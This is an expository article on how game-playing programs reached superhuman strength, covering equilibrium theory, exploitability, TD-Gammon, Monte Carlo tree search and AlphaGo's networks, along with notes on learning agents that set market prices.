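# Superhuman game play from tree search and reinforcement learning, and what it implies for learning agents in markets

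## Games, learning agents and the meaning of "superhuman"

A computer program's play is superhuman when it is better than that of the best human players. Programs have reached this level in games including Go, chess, shogi and poker. The best known of them combine search, which looks ahead through possible moves before picking one, with reinforcement learning, which improves a way of playing by trial and error. Similar learning methods can set prices, bid in auctions and bargain, and game theory, a branch of mathematics, describes both chess matches and markets. The main difference is that one side's gain is always the other's loss in chess, but need not be in a market. Much of the theory behind strong game-playing programs depends on gains and losses offsetting in this way.

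### Games, policies and learning

In game theory, a game has players, a set of moves open to each, rules about what each player knows when moving, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone did. For example, when two people submit sealed bids for the same house, their bids are the moves, neither sees the other's, and the winner's payoff is what the house is worth to her minus the price. Chess has perfect information, because both players see everything that has happened. The house auction and poker are imperfect-information games, because some information is hidden.

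Games also differ in how the players' payoffs relate. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) distinguishes zero-sum games, where the players' payoffs add up to zero, from common-reward games, where everyone receives the same payoff, and general-sum games, where payoffs are unrestricted. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Most markets are general-sum, since a sale can leave both buyer and seller better off.

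A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a person's policy might be to take an umbrella whenever the sky is grey and on one clear day in ten. (Game theorists call a policy a "strategy".) The value of a position is the expected final result from there, given how play continues. A football team two goals up with ten minutes left is in a high-value position, but the value is lower if the team defends badly. Game programs need to estimate value because they cannot look ahead to the end of every line of play. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the classic chess program as having a search function that simulates the look-ahead and an evaluation function that gives a number to each position the search reaches.

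Reinforcement learning improves a policy from rewards, without labelled examples of correct behaviour. A commuter does this when she tries several routes and drifts towards the quicker ones without being told which is right. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the usual assumption is that the agent does not know the function that produces its rewards. It learns about them only by acting and observing the rewards it gets. A shop that does not know its customers' demand is in much the same position.

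In self-play, an agent learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained their poker program Pluribus this way, without human games as input. It began by playing at random and gradually shifted towards the actions that did better against its own earlier play.

### Equilibrium when one side's gain is the other's loss

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show most of the theory. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

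| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the policy that earns the most against given policies of the other players. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock. A learner that always switches to the best response against its latest opponent will therefore cycle through the three moves forever without getting stronger. Playing each move with probability one third avoids this cycle, because every reply then earns 0 on average.

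Minimax reasoning leads to the same policy. Suppose the row player must announce her probabilities before the column player chooses. She should pick the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff, which is the maximum over her policies of the minimum over his. If he must announce first, he should pick the policy that minimizes the expected payoff of her best reply, which is a minimum of a maximum. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that these two payoffs are equal in a finite two-player zero-sum game, so a player loses nothing by announcing her policy (as opposed to her next move). This shared payoff is called the value of the game, and it is 0 in rock-paper-scissors.

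A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. In two-player zero-sum games the equilibria are exactly the minimax pairs, and a simple argument shows why they are so useful there. Write u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff when she plays x and he plays y; his payoff is −u(x, y). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the equilibrium condition for a pair (x\*, y\*) as a double inequality, which holds for every x and y:

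u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y)

The left half means that she cannot gain by leaving x\*, and the right half means that he cannot gain by leaving y\*. Because his gain is her loss, playing x\* guarantees her an expected payoff of at least u(x\*, y\*), the value of the game, against any opponent, even one who has read her source code.

The guarantee concerns averages, so she can still lose any single hand. The value of the game may also favour one seat. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, proved that the dealer has an advantage in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm therefore state that an equilibrium player cannot lose in expectation provided that neither seat has an advantage or the players alternate seats.

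Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable, meaning that one player's half of any equilibrium fits the other player's half of any other. The short proof in *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) rests on the same inequalities. Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) both be equilibria. Applying the condition four times gives

u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₁)

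The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. No strategy can earn more than u(x₂, y₂) against y₂, and no opposing strategy can hold x₁ below u(x₁, y₁). Both values equal u(x₁, y₂), so the pair (x₁, y₂) is also an equilibrium. This is why *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) can use the phrase "Nash strategy" for a single player's strategy, though the phrase has no clear meaning in games in general.

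In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can train alone, find its half of some equilibrium, and then play a stranger without knowing which equilibrium, if any, the stranger is playing. Finding an equilibrium is also comparatively easy in these games. A linear program solves a two-player zero-sum payoff table in polynomial time, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time method for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Brown and Sandholm observe that the programs that had passed humans at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker were all built by trying to approximate an equilibrium, rather than by finding and exploiting an opponent's weaknesses.

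### Two sellers

In a simple example of a market, two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 5 dollars per unit. Each morning, each shop sets a high price of 10 dollars or a low price of 8. Twenty customers come every day and buy from the cheaper shop, splitting evenly if the prices match. If both shops price high, each sells 10 units at a profit of 5 dollars per unit and earns 50. If both price low, each earns 10 × 3 = 30. If only one prices low, it sells all 20 units and earns 60, and the other earns nothing.

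| Daily profit in dollars (A, B) | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A prices low** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

A earns more by charging the low price, whatever B does. If B's price is high, A earns 60 instead of 50, and if B's price is low, A earns 30 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so in the only equilibrium of a single day, both charge the low price and earn 30 each. Both would earn 50 if they both charged the high price, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where no outcome is better for both sides than another. Customers, who are not players in this game, prefer the equilibrium because they pay less.

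The low price still guarantees A its 30 dollars, so this table does not break the guarantee. Both the guarantee and interchangeability fail in Chicken, another standard example in Albrecht and colleagues' textbook. Two drivers on a collision course can each stay on course or swerve. If one stays and the other swerves, they get 7 and 2 respectively; if both swerve, they get 6 each; if both stay, they get 0 each. It is an equilibrium for one driver to stay and the other to swerve, whichever driver stays. If each driver plays her part of the equilibrium she prefers, both stay and get 0. Each policy came from an equilibrium worth 7 to her, but the two together are not an equilibrium, since either driver would have done better to swerve.

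The same problem arises when the sellers meet every day. Suppose each values tomorrow's profit at a fraction γ (the discount factor) of today's, and follows a policy of pricing high until the other prices low, then pricing low forever. Against such a rival, staying high is worth 50/(1 − γ), while undercutting is worth 60 today and 30 a day afterwards, or 60 + 30γ/(1 − γ). Staying high is at least as good whenever γ is one third or more. In that case, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to follow this policy and earn 50 a day. It is also an equilibrium for both to price low every day and earn 30. If one seller follows the first policy and the other always prices low, the first earns 0 on the first day and 30 a day from then on, which is less than it would earn in either equilibrium.

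The folk theorems generalise this. If the players care enough about the future, almost any division of payoffs that gives each player at least what the others cannot stop it from getting is an equilibrium outcome. Sellers can hold a price above the competitive level this way, even though each would gain in the short run by undercutting the others. Such a price is collusive, and economists have run experiments on whether learning programs reach collusive prices on their own.

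Adding players causes a similar problem. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game, in which every player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium and there are infinitely many, so players who each work one out separately will almost certainly end up unevenly spaced. Some games outside the zero-sum class do have interchangeable equilibria, but this has to be proved for each family of games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves it for a family of games, not necessarily zero-sum, between an attacker and a defender of several targets.

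In every game, each player still has a floor, the payoff she can secure even if everyone else sets out to hurt her, and every equilibrium pays her at least that much. For each seller the floor is 30 dollars. A shop that treats its rival as a pure adversary will price low to secure that amount, which also limits the rival to 30 dollars. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) shows more generally that if one of two players uses the policy that holds the other's payoff down as far as possible, no equilibrium is worse for both players than the resulting outcome. Here, that caution can cost a seller 20 dollars a day, though it does no harm in chess.

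### Measuring strength

Chess and Go players are commonly compared by Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated D points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a win. Where draws do not occur, this is her chance of winning. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. The official table of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, uses a slightly different curve but also gives 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. The constant is 10 for established players rated 2400 and above, so beating an equally rated opponent earns them 5 points.

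Elo ratings describe results within a pool of players and represent each player's strength as a single number. Suppose one player in a pool always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. If they play each other equally often, each wins half of its games and all three end up with the same rating. The ratings then predict an even match for pairings that one side wins every time.

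Exploitability avoids this because it does not depend on who is in the pool. It is the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against the opponent who does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each loses an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round to an opponent who always plays paper, so her exploitability is 1/4. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Researchers often report the average over both players, as in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). The paper's stated reason for using exploitability is that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws.

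A policy with low exploitability can earn less against a weak opponent than one that targets the opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, against someone who always plays rock, the uniform policy earns 0 on average and always playing paper earns 1, but always playing paper is as exploitable as always playing rock. *StratFormer* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between safety and exploitation. How far a player should favor exploitation depends on how sure she is of her model of the opponent.

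The measure is also much less meaningful outside two-player zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching policies, both payoffs are within ε of the game's value. Albrecht and colleagues construct a general-sum game whose only equilibrium gives both players 100. Another pair of policies in that game gives both players 1, although neither could gain more than 1 by switching alone. By this measure that pair is nearly an equilibrium, even though each player gets 99 less than at the actual equilibrium.

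### What "superhuman" can mean

In everyday use, "superhuman" means beating the best people. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (2019) has a scale from subhuman through par-human and high-human to superhuman, meaning better than all humans. The evidence is match results, which cover only the opponents who played and the way they played. Brown and Sandholm deliberately aimed for a six-player poker program that consistently defeats elite professionals, because an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees much with six players.

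Playing close to equilibrium is a separate and usually harder standard than beating top humans. Bowling and colleagues, who draw the same distinction, worked out how close is close enough in two-player fixed-bet poker. They imagined someone playing a perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet). Over a lifetime of play, luck could therefore hide an average loss of about a thousandth of a big blind per hand. No human could distinguish a policy with exploitability below that level from a perfect one, so they call the game essentially solved when a program reaches it.

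A program can be among the best in its field and still be highly exploitable. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs from a yearly computer poker competition in which less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three. Their test opponent could query a program's action probabilities for every hand the program might hold. It used them to work out which cards the program was likely to have, then looked a single action ahead. This fairly crude opponent won several big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only three quarters of a big blind per hand, so every program they tested was more exploitable than that player. Conversely, a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has zero exploitability but beats nobody over time.

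The most demanding sense of "superhuman" is that no opponent trained for the purpose can beat the program. Researchers test this by freezing the program and training an adversary whose only reward is winning against it. An exact equilibrium policy would pass on average if the players alternated sides. Nobody can compute the best response in a game as large as Go, so the adversary approximates it. If the adversary wins, the program has a weakness, but if it loses, a better-trained one might still have won. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore define robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary. They also ask whether the program makes game-losing blunders that a human would not, and whether extra search during play repairs the weakness. Go programs far stronger than any human have failed such tests. In one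 case, documented in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the winning adversary itself loses to amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this result, because the amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats the program and the program beats the amateur.

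## Self-play and Monte Carlo tree search before deep networks, 1992–2015

Learning by self-play had an early success in backgammon in the 1990s. Researchers developed Monte Carlo tree search for computer Go in 2006, and the strongest Go programs relied on it for the next decade.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track, and a player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. There are 21 different dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so the number of continuations grows by a factor of several hundred with every turn. A strong program therefore has to evaluate positions well without much search. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built one, TD-Gammon, that learned to do this by playing against itself.

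*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the method. A neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, takes in the number of checkers each side has at each location. It estimates how likely each side is to win, and to win a "gammon", which counts double. The program plays both sides, and on each turn it scores every position it could move to and picks the best one for the side to move.

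The learning rule compares successive estimates. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance in one position and a 70% chance one move later. The later estimate is closer to the end of the game and so usually better informed, and the rule changes the weights to raise the earlier one. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the later estimate. If Yₜ is the network's output at step t and wₜ its weights, the change is

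wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ, summed over k from 1 to t

Here α is a small constant, and ∇Yₖ is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate for position k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. With λ = 0.7, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets 0.7 of the full correction, and the one before that gets 0.49. This method is called temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the program's name.

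The network started with random weights, so its first moves were random. Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed checkers. With only the raw board as input, Tesauro's best network reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 training games. It was about as good as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. He then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which encode concepts that experts use, and the combination far surpassed both. The version that challenged champions therefore used human expertise in its inputs, although it never trained on human games. According to *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, a short web history, version 2.1 had played 1.5 million games by 1993.

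TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, which also looked two half-moves ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Because of the dice, a few dozen games cannot separate players this close, and Tesauro concedes that the experts' verdicts are partly subjective. Robertie put the program within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, thought it judged positions far better than he did, though he could still beat it on technique. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move, and slotting virtually disappeared from tournaments.

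Tesauro mainly credits the dice for this success in backgammon. A learner must sometimes explore positions its current policy would not reach, and dice force both players to do so. In a game without chance, a program that always plays its favourite move against itself may see only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible policy that looks fine within that set. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go. Dice also help bring even random games to an end, so the learner always gets a result to learn from. And they make the value of a position change smoothly, whereas one misplaced piece in chess can turn a win into a loss. Backgammon also gave the network an easy first step, because a rule that simply adds up good and bad features, such as "exposed checkers are bad", already beats human beginners. In chess and Go, the worth of a piece depends much more on the pieces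 around it, and Tesauro guessed that a simple sum might play worse than a beginner.

He suggested adding noise to deterministic games, for example by randomizing the starting positions. He also mentioned financial trading as a possible application, with a warning: a game can supply unlimited simulated experience, while a trading program may have only a fixed stock of historical data. (He later worked on pricing agents himself.)

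### Why Go defeated the older search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and the player who surrounds more territory, counting captures, wins. Programs had beaten human champions at chess and checkers using minimax search. The program builds a tree of moves to some depth, applies its evaluation function to the final positions, and works backwards, taking the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the answer.

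A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, against 37 in chess, and a typical game lasts 300 turns instead of 57, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey. Without pruning, looking four turns ahead means examining 1.6 billion lines of play in Go and fewer than 2 million in chess. Go positions were also harder to evaluate. Counting pieces is a decent first guess in chess, but a Go player often gains territory by accepting a worse position elsewhere, and the best hand-written evaluation functions were at beginner level.

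Evaluation was probably the more serious problem. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, pointed out that Go on a small 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn. Yet chess methods failed to produce a 9×9 player stronger than experienced humans. He thought one reason was that a chess program can stop its search at quiet positions, where no captures are pending, while Go positions are hardly ever quiet.

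Some researchers had tried to do without an evaluation function. Their programs estimated the value of a position by playing many games from it to the end, with random moves for both sides, and averaging the results. These games are called simulations or playouts. The end of a game is easy to score, so the method needs no expert knowledge. But random opponents miss refutations. If a move wins unless the opponent finds one particular reply out of 50, a random opponent finds that reply only 2% of the time, so a losing move may look nearly perfect.

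### Growing a tree from simulations

The solution in 2006 was to use the results of early simulations to choose later ones. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) describes how Crazy Stone kept a tree of the positions near the current one, with running statistics for each, and gave more simulations to moves that had done well. Earlier programs had cut off moves that looked bad, but Coulom never let a move's chance of selection fall to zero, because a move may look bad until the search finds the strong follow-up. The same year, Kocsis and Szepesvari's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* introduced UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), an algorithm with a simple rule for dividing up the simulations.

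In its standard form, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeats four phases until time runs out.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest score, until it reaches a move that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays the game out from there with a fast, partly random policy.
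4. Backup: it updates every position along the path, adding one visit and, for the side that won, one win.

It then plays the move with the best average or, in many programs, the most visits.

The score in the selection phase comes from the study of bandit problems. A gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Each coin can go into the machine that has paid best so far or into another that might turn out to be better. Kocsis and Szepesvari treated every position in the tree as a separate problem of this kind, with moves as the machines and simulation results as the payouts. The rule they borrowed, UCB1, gives each move the score

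w/n + c · √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, w is how many of them won for the player choosing it, N is the number of simulations through the position, and c is a constant. The left term is the win rate. The right term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a move gets more simulations and grows slowly while other moves get them. UCB1 uses c = √2, about 1.414, and programs usually tune it.

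Suppose a position has had 14 simulations, in which move A won 7 of 10 and move B won 2 of 4. The natural logarithm of 14 is 2.64, so A scores 0.7 + 1.414 × √(2.64/10) = 1.43 and B scores 0.5 + 1.414 × √(2.64/4) = 1.65. The search tries B next, although A has the better win rate. If B loses that simulation, its record is 2 of 5 and it still leads, 1.441 to 1.436. If B loses again, its score drops to 1.29 and the search returns to A.

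The rule also handles the hidden refutation. Once the tree includes the opponent's 50 replies, selection at that position favours the replies that score best for the opponent. The refuting reply gets a growing share of the simulations, and the original move's average result falls towards a loss.

Coulom measured the errors in two ways of estimating a position's value from a limited number of simulations. A plain average undervalues the position because it includes simulations spent on bad moves. The maximum, which is the value of the best-looking move, overvalues it because with few simulations that move is likely to be the luckiest. With 128 simulations on a 9×9 board, the maximum was too high by 37 points of score on average, while the plain average was too low by about 3. With a quarter of a million simulations, the maximum was more accurate. Crazy Stone therefore shifted gradually from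 the average to the maximum as the number of simulations grew. Researchers still disagree about which to use. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, describes a search that uses no simulations, extends the best line found so far by one move at a time and backs up minimax values. Athénan, the program built on it, won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad in six years.

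### Convergence, and how slow it can be

In a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, UCT converges to the minimax choice as the number of simulations grows. The argument works backwards from the end of the game. Because ln N grows without limit, the bonus of a neglected move eventually exceeds every other score, so UCT tries every move infinitely often. In a position whose moves all end the game, each move's win rate is exact after one try. UCT can select a move that is worse than the best one by a gap Δ only while its bonus covers the gap, so only while n is below c² ln N / Δ². For a gap of 0.1 and a million simulations, that is fewer than 2,800 visits, or 0.3% of the total. As N grows, the share of visits that go to worse moves falls to zero, and the position's average approaches the value of its best move. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the root. At the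 opponent's turns, the best move is the one that is best for the opponent, so the limit is the minimax value.

Kocsis and Szepesvari stated that the chance of choosing a wrong move falls polynomially with the number of simulations. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), Shah, Xie and Xu found a gap in the proof. One step assumes a kind of independence between simulations that does not hold, because what happens at a position depends on everything the search has learned below it. They proved a rate for a modified rule, in which the bonus grows with the fourth root of N instead of the square root of its logarithm. Their theorem covers a single decision-maker in a deterministic environment. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends the analysis to environments with chance.

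In bad cases UCT is far too slow to be useful. Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed one in 2007, and Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the proof. In a 16-step example, a player can stop or continue at each step. Stopping at once gives a reward of 15/16, stopping at the next step gives 14/16, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives 1. The rewards near the start therefore favour stopping. Orseau and Munos show that before UCT first reaches the end of such a chain of length D, the parent of a position with m visits must have at least e^(m/(2D²)) visits. They also show that visits at least double with each step towards the root, so the position two steps in has at least 8,192. Its parent then needs at least e^16, almost 9 million, and the root needs more than 10^7,500 simulations. A program could instead try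 all 65,536 lines of play in a full binary tree of that depth.

Go does not seem to be like this. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such worst-case results do not explain why UCT works in Go with the few simulations a program has time to run. The most likely explanation, given in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, is that simulation works where a shallow search already gives a fair idea of what a deeper one would find. Kocsis and Szepesvari's own experiments fit this. They built random game trees in which the result depends on a total accumulated over the whole game, roughly as in Go. UCT needed about as many simulations to find the right move as alpha-beta needed to examine positions, and fewer if some errors were acceptable.

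### Go programs from 2006 to 2015

Crazy Stone won the 9×9 gold medal at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, but it lost most of its games in Coulom's 100-game matches against GNU Go, a conventional program. It won 25% with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 and 36% with 16. It usually lost because of long tactical sequences and won through better judgement of the whole board. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board would be reasonable on 19×19.

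MoGo, a French Go program, added a shortcut called RAVE to Monte Carlo tree search. RAVE credits a move with the result of every simulation in which the player made it at any later point. In Go a good move is often still good a few turns later, so this quickly gives a rough estimate of every move, and the program relies on it less as real visits accumulate. MoGo also started new moves with imaginary wins and visits. At first these came from reinforcement learning by self-play, and later, with better results, from patterns in expert games plus hand-written knowledge. MoGo played best with c = 0, which means no exploration bonus. The survey's explanation is that RAVE keeps updating moves the search has not selected, so the bonus is less necessary. However, the convergence argument depends on that bonus, so MoGo's best setting lost the guarantee.

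Go ranks show how much programs improved with MCTS. As amateurs improve, their ranks count down through the kyu grades and then up through the dan grades. Each step is worth about one handicap stone, a free stone that the weaker player places before the game starts. Professionals have a separate scale up to 9 dan. Before MCTS, the best conventional programs were ranked 6 kyu on the KGS Go server. By 2012 the program Zen was 4 dan there, in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. The handicaps that programs received against professionals also shrank. In the table, the games up to 2010 come from the same survey and the later ones from computer-go.info, a site that lists human–computer matches.

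| Year | Professional | Program | Handicap stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | MoGo | 9 | Program |
| 2008 | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 8, then 7 | Program, twice |
| 2009 | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | MoGo | 7 | Program |
| 2010 | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | Zen | 6 | Program |
| 2012 | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | Zen | 5, then 4 | Program, twice |
| 2014 | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 4 | Program |
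| 2014 | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | Professional |
| 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | DolBaram | 4 | Program |
| 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 3 | Professional |

These are single games on very different machines. MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer in 2008, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, and Crazy Stone on an 8-core personal computer. The survey also picked out the programs' wins, and Zen had lost to Aoba at six stones in 2009. Still, from 2012 on, a four-stone handicap fairly consistently made for a roughly even match between a program and a top professional. The handicap changed little after that, which fits Plaat's description of a field stuck for years around strong amateur level. In November 2015 Lian Xiao, a 7-dan professional, beat DolBaram at four and five stones and lost only at six.

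Even strong amateurs were ahead of the programs in games without a handicap. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. On the 9×9 board, the program Fuego won an even game against Zhou Junxun in 2009, but three professionals beat Zen 6–0 on that board size in 2012.

Match results also depend on how well the human knows the program. Computer-go.info gives the example of HandTalk, a conventional program of the 1990s. In 1995 two trainee professionals who had each played it only once before lost while giving it 13 stones. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur who had studied its weaknesses, gave it 20 stones and won, though possibly against a weaker commercial version. According to the site, Monte Carlo programs are harder to exploit this way because their play is partly random, so a human cannot count on them to repeat a blunder.

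The month before Lian's match, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that used neural networks in its tree search, had beaten the professional Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap. The result became public in January 2016.

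## From AlphaGo to AlphaZero, 2015–2018

AlphaGo kept the tree search of earlier Go programs and added two deep neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to evaluate positions. The first version learned from human games, then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind then stopped training on human games, and later removed most of the parts specific to Go. By the end of 2017 it had one algorithm that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone.

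### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo's policy network gave a probability for each legal move in a position, and its value network estimated the final result as a number between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. Both networks were convolutional, a design that had worked well for recognizing images. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, so later layers can respond to larger patterns of stones.

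*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages of training. In the first, the policy network learned to predict human moves from about 29 million positions, taken from 160,000 games on the KGS server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. For each position, the training rule raised the probability of the move the human had chosen. On positions not used in training, the move the network rated most probable matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from other groups.

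The team also needed a policy fast enough to play thousands of games to the end during a search. This "rollout policy" adds up weights for small patterns of stones around the candidate move and the previous one. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), its input is 109,747 yes-or-no features. It matched the human move only 24% of the time, but it picked a move in 2 microseconds, 1,500 times as fast as the policy network, which took 3 milliseconds.

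In the second stage, a copy of the policy network improved by reinforcement learning. It played against earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from a pool, because a network that meets only its latest self may learn to beat just that one opponent. After each game, every move it had made changed the weights ρ as follows:

change in ρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s)/∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s, and z is 1 after a win and −1 after a loss. A win therefore makes all of the winner's moves more likely, including the blunders. One game is very poor evidence about any one move, but good moves appear more often in won games, and the team ran about 1.3 million games. The refined network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a tree-search program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

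The third stage produced the value network, which predicts who wins when the refined policy plays both sides. This prediction stands in for the result under perfect play, which nobody knows. The team first trained the network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on a single position from each. The two errors were then nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the refined policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

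### Joining the networks to the search

The four phases of Monte Carlo tree search stayed the same, but the networks changed what happens in them. In the selection phase, the program picks the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average result so far and

U = c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, called its prior. N is the number of visits to the move, ΣN is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant, which AlphaGo set to 5. The rule, called PUCT, is a variant of one that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. When two moves have the same number of visits, the older UCB1 rule gives them the same bonus, while PUCT gives ten times the bonus to a move that the network considers ten times as likely. The search can therefore largely ignore most of the 200 or so legal moves. In a long search, the choice of move still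 depends mainly on the average result.

When a simulation leaves the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways and averages the results. The value network estimates the position's value as v, and the rollout policy plays the game to the end, with result z. If the value network gives 0.3 and the rollout ends in a loss, the position scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35, and the backup phase passes this score up the tree. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few lucky results can distort an average more easily than a visit count.

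The search took its priors from the network that imitated humans. The network refined by reinforcement learning was the stronger player, but when Silver and colleagues tried both, the imitator worked better inside the search. They guessed that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The refined network therefore contributed to the finished program only by generating training games for the value network.

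The team also measured each part's contribution by playing versions with parts missing against each other at 5 seconds per move. Versions without the policy network took their priors from a simple pattern-based policy.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
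| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1,929 |

In 2015 AlphaGo still played better with playouts alone than with the value network alone. The full version used both and won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one. Playouts follow a weak policy but score the end of the game exactly, while the value network estimates the outcome of much stronger play and can be wrong. The full version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

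### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and move 37

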